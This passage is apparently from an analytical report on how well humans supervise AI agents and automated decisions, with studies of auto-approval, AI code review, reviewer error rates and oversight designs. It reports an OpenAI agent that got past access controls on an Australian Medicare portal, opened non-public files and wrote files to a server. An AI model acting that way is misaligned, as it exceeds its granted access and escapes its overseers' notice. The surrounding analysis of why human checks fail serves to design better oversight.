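The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence against complacency than it appears. Users who approve each command can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. If they interrupted 1 per cent of turns when approving by hand and 21 per cent when approving automatically, the overall rate would rise from 5 to 9 per cent as the share of automatic sessions doubled from 20 to 40 per cent. This assumes equally long sessions, but it doesn't require anyone to have become more watchful. A rate of 21 per cent seems high, so something else probably contributed too, though not necessarily vigilance. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which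 need more human input.

People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent, and because they already had enough help in 7 per cent.

The most experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. Someone who signed up in September had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750 by February, when the study appeared. Such heavy users might have preferred automatic approval from their first week.

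To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how many errors users let through. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 turns contain an error the user would want to stop:

| | New user | Experienced and selective | Experienced and complacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns interrupted | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Interruptions that stop an error | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Errors that continue | 30 | 10 | 40 |

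Both experienced users interrupt 9 per cent of turns, but one lets through four times as many errors as the other. The study counted interruptions but not the errors that users missed. A better study would follow the same people over time, record which changes they open afterwards, and compare how they treat reversible and irreversible actions. Someone who ignores small edits but stops the agent before it touches customer data is supervising selectively, even if they approve most actions automatically.

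### An independent check

Anthropic was measuring its own product, and its own model did much of the classification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with several coding agents from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted between 3.5 and 5.2 per cent of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. This rate stayed stable over the months of the study, which doesn't contradict the increase Anthropic found, because the calendar month is a poor measure of how long each person has used the tool.

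The two studies differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, but in the open-source sessions it asked in only about 3 per cent of turns, less often than people interrupted it.

Users mostly corrected the agent after it had finished. They rejected its output, asked for changes or reported a failure after about 46 per cent of prompts. This suggests that people can stay quite active when an agent acts first and informs them afterwards.

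However, active users still let flaws through. They objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they shared the work, but an automated scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in the agent-written code, compared with 0.15 in shared work and 0.12 in code that people wrote alone. The projects may have differed in other ways, and developers who publish their logs are not typical, but the number of objections is a poor measure of how many errors people catch.

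### How much protection the prompts gave

Automatic approval removes a human check on every command, so the added risk depends on how well people perform that check. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. As in the submarine and gauge tasks, a long run of correct behaviour seems to have led people to stop checking.

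The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. People refused only six of the 116 it let through, about 5 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent of those it blocked (calculated from the published counts). Requiring human approval for every command as well would therefore have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

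These results probably understate how well developers protect their own projects, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes. Still, the test used planted errors, so it was possible to count how many people caught them, which the study of interruptions could not do.

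Ordinary approval rates are harder to interpret. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but if 97 per cent of the commands are harmless, a careful user would do the same. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes. A plan requires one decision about the whole task, so users may give it more thought than the fiftieth command. But they also reject plans because they want something different, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger in a plan than in a command.

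### Review when output doubles

Letting an agent edit files freely is less risky if someone checks the result before anyone uses it. Most software teams do this through pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before adding them to the shared code. The agent can then edit without asking first (act-then-inform), but adding its edits to the shared code still requires a person's approval (the consent level), provided that reviewers keep up with the agent's changes.

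*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

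The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end, and the shares convert roughly as follows:

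| Human review | Of 100 at the start | Of 310 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests in total, so they hadn't stopped reviewing. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully before approving it without comment, but the records don't show how often.

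Other studies find less review of AI-assisted code, though not on every measure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted code and to 46 per cent for other code. Because both fell, a shortage of reviewers' time could be a better explanation than misplaced trust in AI.

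*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got approval faster than core members. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones, even though the agents' requests merged faster. A study by He and colleagues also found slightly more comments on AI-written pull requests than on similar ones by the same authors, and a longer wait between the first review and the merge. Reviewers may engage closely with some AI-written code while a growing amount gets no human attention.

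### What stable merge and revert rates prove

At the company, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Developers would probably have reverted more changes if thinner review had let through many that visibly broke the product.

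The merge rate shows little beyond that, because the review that decides what gets merged had become more lenient. Reverts are more informative, but they happen only when someone notices a problem and undoes the change instead of repairing it. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 changes are faulty, and developers notice and revert half of them. If the faults double to 40 but developers notice and revert only a quarter, the revert rate stays at ten per 1,000 while the unnoticed faults triple from ten to 30. Michigan's appeals had the same limitation, since they revealed only the errors that someone had challenged.

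He and colleagues also looked for later repairs. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than a new feature. This check could miss repairs by colleagues, repairs elsewhere and faults that appeared later. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than pull requests overall, 2.6 times against 1.8, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones. They found no sudden drop in quality but could not rule out hidden problems.

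### A breach found two months later

An incident in Australia shows how long an agent's act can go unnoticed. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending in June got past access controls on a government website. The site publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, the agent opened non-public files and wrote files onto an internal server. OpenAI says this happened during an internal evaluation, so the agent was not working for a customer who had switched off the approval prompts.

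Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that compiles press reports and OpenAI's account, dates the access to 18 June. OpenAI discovered it in mid-August while reviewing earlier agent activity after a separate incident in July. It notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

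The harm appears to have been limited. The portal held aggregate statistics, and neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that the agent reached patient records. If it had, the delay could have mattered far more. A programmer can restore an old version of a file after two months almost as easily as after two minutes, but people whose medical records have leaked need to know quickly to limit the damage. The government's own systems hadn't detected the breach either, so for 84 days its agencies had no reason to check which files the agent had left behind or to close the route it had used.

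## How much a reviewer can correct, and which designs help

Human review can make a machine's decisions less accurate, because a reviewer may change a correct decision to a wrong one. If errors are rare and the reviewer checks decisions at random, the new errors can outnumber the corrections. Designs that direct the reviewer to doubtful decisions can lead to more corrections than new errors, though much of the evidence for these designs comes from related tasks such as baggage screening and robot control.

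### What a review is worth

Suppose a machine makes N decisions and a share e of them is wrong. The reviewer opens a share r at random (the review rate) and corrects a share d of the wrong decisions they open (the catch rate). They also wrongly change a share f of the correct decisions they open. The expected net gain in correct decisions is:

N × r × [e × d − (1 − e) × f]

This assumes that both kinds of error are equally harmful and that every correction arrives in time. It leaves out missed targets, which a reviewer cannot correct at any review rate.

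The table applies this to a drone mission with 24 events and two mislabels. The published results give neither d nor f, so d = 0.8 and f = 0.05 are illustrative values.

| Events opened | Mislabels among them | Corrections | New errors | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 12 at random | 1 on average | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 6 that include both mislabels | 2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

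A reviewer who opens six well-chosen events improves the labels nearly three times as much as one who opens all 24, and does a quarter of the work. Both correct the same number of mislabels, but the reviewer who opens six has fewer chances to change a correct label to a wrong one.

Reviewing decisions at random helps only if e/(1 − e) is greater than f/d, where e is the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, f is the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overturns, and d is the share of errors the reviewer corrects. If f is 5 per cent and d is 80 per cent, the machine has to be wrong more than about 5.9 per cent of the time. The drones' error share of 8.3 per cent is just above that threshold. At an error share of 1 per cent, a reviewer who opened all of 1,000 decisions would correct eight of the ten errors and create about 50 new ones. Opening fewer would do less harm.

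The result changes if one kind of error is worse than the other. At an error share of 1 per cent, random review is worthwhile if leaving an error in place is more than about 6.2 times as harmful as changing a correct decision. Airport screening easily meets that condition, since overlooking a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless bag, but correcting the labels on a map may not.

A second person can also reduce the harm by checking only the proposed changes. In the example with 1,000 decisions, the first reviewer would propose about 58 changes. If the second person judged them independently and equally well, about 6.4 corrections and 2.5 new errors would be approved, for a net gain of 3.9 instead of a net loss of 41.5. Real pairs will probably do worse because their mistakes tend to overlap, as with two pilots in a cockpit.

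### Fewer checks or faster ones

Checking all 24 events at 12.5 seconds each would take a participant in the drone missions the full 300 seconds and leave no time for the video. If they spent half the mission on the video, they would have time for 12 checks.

Reviewers could also open all 24 events for 6.25 seconds each. If the shorter look reduced the catch rate from 0.8 to 0.5, they would correct one mislabel and create 1.1 new errors, for a net loss of 0.1. Opening 12 events carefully would still give a net gain of 0.25. A high review rate is therefore a poor target, because reviewers can reach it by looking less carefully.

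### The low-prevalence effect

The catch rate also depends on how common errors are. People searching for something rare miss it more often when it appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7 to 30 per cent as the share of displays with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. Targets can be even rarer in real searches, such as breast screening in North America, which finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

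Someone reviewing a machine's labels is looking for the wrong ones, which become rarer as the machine improves. The reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share of a better machine's errors. If the percentages from Wolfe's experiment applied to label review, a reviewer checking 1,000 decisions would miss 35 errors if there were 500 (7%) and three if there were ten (30%). The better machine would still produce the better result, but the reviewer would contribute less to it.

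*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items showed no reliable change. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly.

The true average shift may be smaller than the published one, because small studies tended to report larger shifts. Caruso and colleagues were also able to analyse only some of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons, fewer than half.

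A reviewer who requires more evidence before overruling the machine catches fewer errors but overturns fewer correct decisions. The table shows this trade-off for 1,000 decisions, ten of which are errors. It uses the standard signal detection model and holds the reviewer's ability constant at the level that gives d = 0.8 and f = 0.05.

| Catch rate | Correct decisions wrongly changed | Corrections | New errors | Net gain |
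|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 8 | 49.5 | −41.5 |
| 60% | 1.3% | 6 | 12.6 | −6.6 |
| 40% | 0.3% | 4 | 3.0 | +1.0 |

The reviewer with the lowest catch rate does best here, so reluctance to overrule a very reliable machine can be sensible. But if an uncorrected error were 50 times as bad as a wrongful change, the reviewer with the highest catch rate would do best. The low-prevalence effect is dangerous in searches for weapons and tumours because missing one does much more harm than a false alarm.

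Reviewing labels one at a time also differs from searching a crowded display. Caruso and colleagues describe work by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted single items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people widened it, which is the opposite of the shift seen in search. A reviewer who never learns whether their changes were right might likewise start treating borderline labels as wrong. Which tendency would prevail when people review a machine's labels is an open question.

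*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists failed remedies, including showing searchers which areas they had not looked at and splitting the display into two parts. Adding a second searcher helped in some studies but not in others.

Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target worked better. The effect disappeared, but it came back when people then had to decide whether that item was a target. A review screen could similarly ask the reviewer to pick the most doubtful of six labels, but the reviewer would still have to decide whether to change it.

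### Planted errors

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports use threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener spots it, the software immediately tells them it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the system makes threats appear more often, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures their performance. Becker and colleagues add that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

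Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find the real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among L-like shapes, and one in ten ordinary displays contained a T. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either in a block, with a T in half of them, or scattered through the task, with a T in all of them. Both methods raised detection in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent.

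In a second experiment, 160 people looked for either a T or an O. The more often the planted target was a T, the more their detection of real Ts improved, and the same held for Os. Detection did not improve for a target that the researchers never planted.

In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 people, planted targets raised detection from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent. This may be because people looked earlier at items that resembled the more frequently planted target. They did not inspect significantly more items before giving up.

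Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations tried by Wolfe and colleagues. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. Test cases might still be useful where a second reader is too expensive.

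Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger when searchers got feedback after every response, perhaps because they keep learning that "no target" was the right answer. The fourth experiment by Becker and colleagues suggests that planted targets help by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone. Becker and colleagues gave no feedback on ordinary displays, and a review system could do the same by commenting on planted errors but not on routine confirmations.

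Planting errors in a machine's output would add little to the reviewer's work. If 1,000 decisions contain ten real errors, adding 50 decisions with wrong labels raises the share of errors from 1 to 5.7 per cent, and the reviewer has only 5 per cent more decisions to check. It would also let an organisation measure what share of errors the reviewer catches, which it cannot learn from ordinary approvals.

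But airport screeners look at every bag, whereas a person with a veto may never open the list of finished decisions. Planted errors would reveal this neglect but not fix it. The system would also have to keep planted labels away from anyone who might act on them. The tests might not help with kinds of error that nobody had thought to plant.

### Ranking and random audits

A machine can give each label a confidence score and list the least certain labels first. If the scores are informative, the reviewer gets something close to the six events that included both mislabels. If the machine gives one of the mislabels a high confidence score, the six least certain events include only the other. The reviewer then gains 0.55 on average, which is still better than opening 12 at random, but cannot find the high-confidence error, even if the machine repeats it every day.

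*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2010) tested a computer that ranked robots by how much they needed attention. Twelve people each supervised eight simulated robots that were collecting objects from a building. Depending on the mission, the computer chose the next robot, highlighted the robots it recommended or left the choice to the person. Scores did not differ significantly between the three arrangements.

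People took about 1.6 seconds longer with each robot when the computer chose it than when they chose it themselves, partly because they had to work out what the robot was doing. The computer's model also made inaccurate predictions, because an upgrade had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive and cut the average time for a visual search from 20 to 15 seconds.

Eight of the 12 people liked the highlighting best, and several said it drew their attention to robots they might have missed. This is weak evidence for suggesting an order rather than imposing one, and it does not show that people catch more wrong labels with a ranked list.

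Random audits can expose confident errors that reviewers can miss when they work from a ranking, because every decision has the same chance of selection. They correct very few errors directly. If 10,000 decisions include 100 errors, an audit of 200 will typically contain two. The main benefit is an estimate of the error rate, which can help an organisation decide whether to switch the machine off or review far more of its work. Checking 20 of Michigan's computer-only fraud findings would probably have been enough to make that decision, since about 17 would have been wrong at the reversal rate the state later found.

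An auditor's own mistakes can distort the estimate when errors are rare. With d = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the auditor of those 200 decisions would flag 1.6 real errors and 9.9 correct decisions. The apparent error rate would be 5.75 per cent, nearly six times the true one. Examining only the flagged decisions, about a dozen, more carefully would remove most of this distortion.

A reviewer with time for six checks could combine the methods by checking the four labels with the lowest confidence scores and two others chosen at random. The random checks would usually find no errors, but over many missions they would show whether the confidence scores were reliable.

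### Explanations and raw evidence

An explanation could raise the catch rate, d, by pointing the reviewer to evidence, such as the part of a photograph that led the drone to label a soldier an enemy. It could also lower f, the rate at which the reviewer changes correct labels, and this may matter more. When the reviewer opens 12 of the 24 events at random, raising d from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.1 corrections on average, while halving f prevents about 0.28 new errors.

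*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes the closest evidence, an experiment by Rovira and colleagues that compared facts with recommendations. People chose the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to fight it. Some saw possible pairings with facts such as distances. Others saw all the pairings ranked, only the top three, or only the best one. The aid was right 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

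Correct recommendations improved accuracy more than the facts did. Wrong recommendations sharply reduced accuracy, whether people saw one option or a full ranked list, but wrong information without a ranking did not. The harm was greater with the aid that was right 80 per cent of the time, probably because people had more reason to follow it.

A display that shows a contact's height, speed and course may therefore protect against the machine's errors better than one that shows only a verdict. But an explanation that makes the case for the verdict could work like another recommendation. An explanation also adds little if it repeats faulty evidence. The Patriot crew, for example, could have read that the Tornado had not answered an identification query. Reading takes time too, and if it took five of the 12.5 seconds, the reviewer would have 7.5 left to examine the photograph.

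### Two separate pictures on a warship

The Dutch naval design that de Greef and Arciszewski describe lists doubtful labels without relying on the machine's confidence. The computer always labels each contact, even when the officer is working on the same one. It stores its labels separately from the officer's, so the software can compare the two and alert the officer to differences.

The designers wanted to keep these alerts informative. *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control* (de Greef and Arciszewski, 2007) explains that the system alerts the officer to new information about a contact only if the officer's record differs from the system's. An officer who has already marked an aircraft as hostile gets no alert when the computer also classifies it as hostile.

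Suppose the officer and the computer each mislabel ten of 100 contacts, and their errors are independent. On average, the computer alone mislabels nine, the officer alone mislabels nine, and both mislabel one. The differences between their labels then produce at least 18 alerts, about half of which involve an error by the computer. An officer who opened contacts at random would find a computer error only one time in ten.

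The design fails when the officer and the computer make the same mistake, because then there is no difference to report. This will happen more often than the example suggests, since both may rely on the same radar. Separate records also require the officer to classify the contacts, which is the work a veto is supposed to save. If the computer takes over a contact and the officer never forms a view of it, the comparison cannot catch an error by the computer.

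The naval design also has a safeguard for contacts that the crew overlooks. Even if the crew is not overloaded, the computer steps in when an unidentified contact comes within a set distance or when the crew has not engaged an approaching missile by a certain range.

In a test with eight naval officers in a realistic command environment, *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* found an overall efficiency effect of 60 per cent, or 65 per cent in the more complicated scenarios, and no negative side effects. De Greef and Arciszewski describe what appears to be the same test, in which four warfare officers and four assistants dealt with conventional warfare and smuggling in scenarios of about 20 minutes. Their reported workload and trust did not differ between the adaptive and non-adaptive systems.

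These results concern adaptive automation, in which the computer takes over more work when the officer seems overloaded and hands it back later. They don't show how much the VETO level or the alerts contributed. The test included only eight officers, so it could also easily have missed a rare but serious side effect.

### Changing the level with workload

Adaptive automation could keep people practised in quiet periods and let the machine act alone only when they can't keep up. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a study by Hilburn and colleagues in which military air traffic controllers used an aid that worked out descent paths. The controllers' pupils and heart rates indicated less strain when the aid appeared only in heavy traffic than when it stayed on throughout.

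Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also report an experiment in which people supervised an aerial and a ground robot. For one group, software took over identifying targets if a person noticed fewer than half of the changes on a map. This group then noticed more changes than a group that got the software regardless of performance, and both groups did better than people without the software. But the researchers did not measure whether people caught the software's errors.

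The system also needs a reliable sign that the person is overloaded. When the Dutch officers worked without adaptive help, they responded more slowly in the harder smuggling scenarios and left more alerts waiting, but they did not rate their workload higher. They seem to have kept the effort comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship. One said he should have given the maximum rating much of the time, because he had not finished the work.

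Response times alone are not enough either. In an earlier test of the workstation, one officer received only 21 alerts in a scenario, with long gaps between them, so the system would often have had no recent response to measure. De Greef and Arciszewski therefore also used the number of contacts and how ambiguous they were. Letting people choose the level themselves would make the system more predictable but give them another task when they were busiest.

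At the veto level, adaptive switching has a further drawback, because the machine starts confirming its own labels just when nobody has time to check them. If the number of events in five minutes rose from 24 to 48, a reviewer doing nothing else would have 6.25 seconds for each. The software could mark these decisions for review when the load falls, but that helps only if a late correction is still useful.

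### Delay, undo and consent for grave acts

Review helps less when corrections come late. If s is the share of an error's harm that a correction can still prevent, the gain from review is N × r × [e × d × s − (1 − e) × f]. If half the harm has already occurred when the reviewer opens 12 of the 24 events at random, the corrections prevent the harm of 0.4 errors instead of 0.8. The review also introduces 0.55 new errors, so it does more harm than good.

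A delay before the machine acts prevents this loss for every decision the reviewer checks in time. If each check takes 12.5 seconds, the reviewer can finish two in a 30-second window. When five events arrive together, the decisions on the other three take effect unchecked. A five-minute window would give the reviewer time to check all 24 events, but it would also delay the 22 correct decisions.

A delay gives people more time but doesn't ensure that they use it well. Becker and colleagues note that making searchers wait before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect, although Caruso and colleagues cite work in which a forced delay reduced the shift. Extra seconds also aren't enough for a reviewer to decide when to intervene if the missing evidence arrives later, as with the silent aircraft in the air traffic exercise.

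An undo function keeps s high after the machine acts, as long as nothing irreversible has happened. It also reduces the harm from wrongful changes, because someone can reverse those too. But restoring the original label doesn't recall a convoy that left because of the wrong one. A useful undo function would therefore record which decisions relied on each label, so that the reviewer could warn the people who had acted on a wrong one.

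A designer can require consent for acts that nobody can undo and leave everything else at the veto level. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give the example of THAAD, an American defence against ballistic missiles, which automates much of the detection, analysis and choice of action but leaves a person in control of carrying it out. Requiring consent for only a few grave acts also limits the number of prompts, which may help people keep reading them.

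Deciding which acts count as grave is difficult. If the drones needed consent only for "enemy" labels, the participant would confirm about ten labels instead of 24. But if a drone marked an enemy soldier as friendly, no one would have to confirm the label, so the machine's own mistake would remove the safeguard, as happens with Patriot's automatic mode for missiles.

Requiring the participant's consent before the convoy departs would avoid this problem. The participant would first have to open every photograph taken along the chosen road, whether it was labelled friendly, neutral or enemy. With 24 events spread evenly over four roads, that means six photographs, or 75 seconds at 12.5 seconds each. The check would still not reveal a soldier whom the drones had never photographed.
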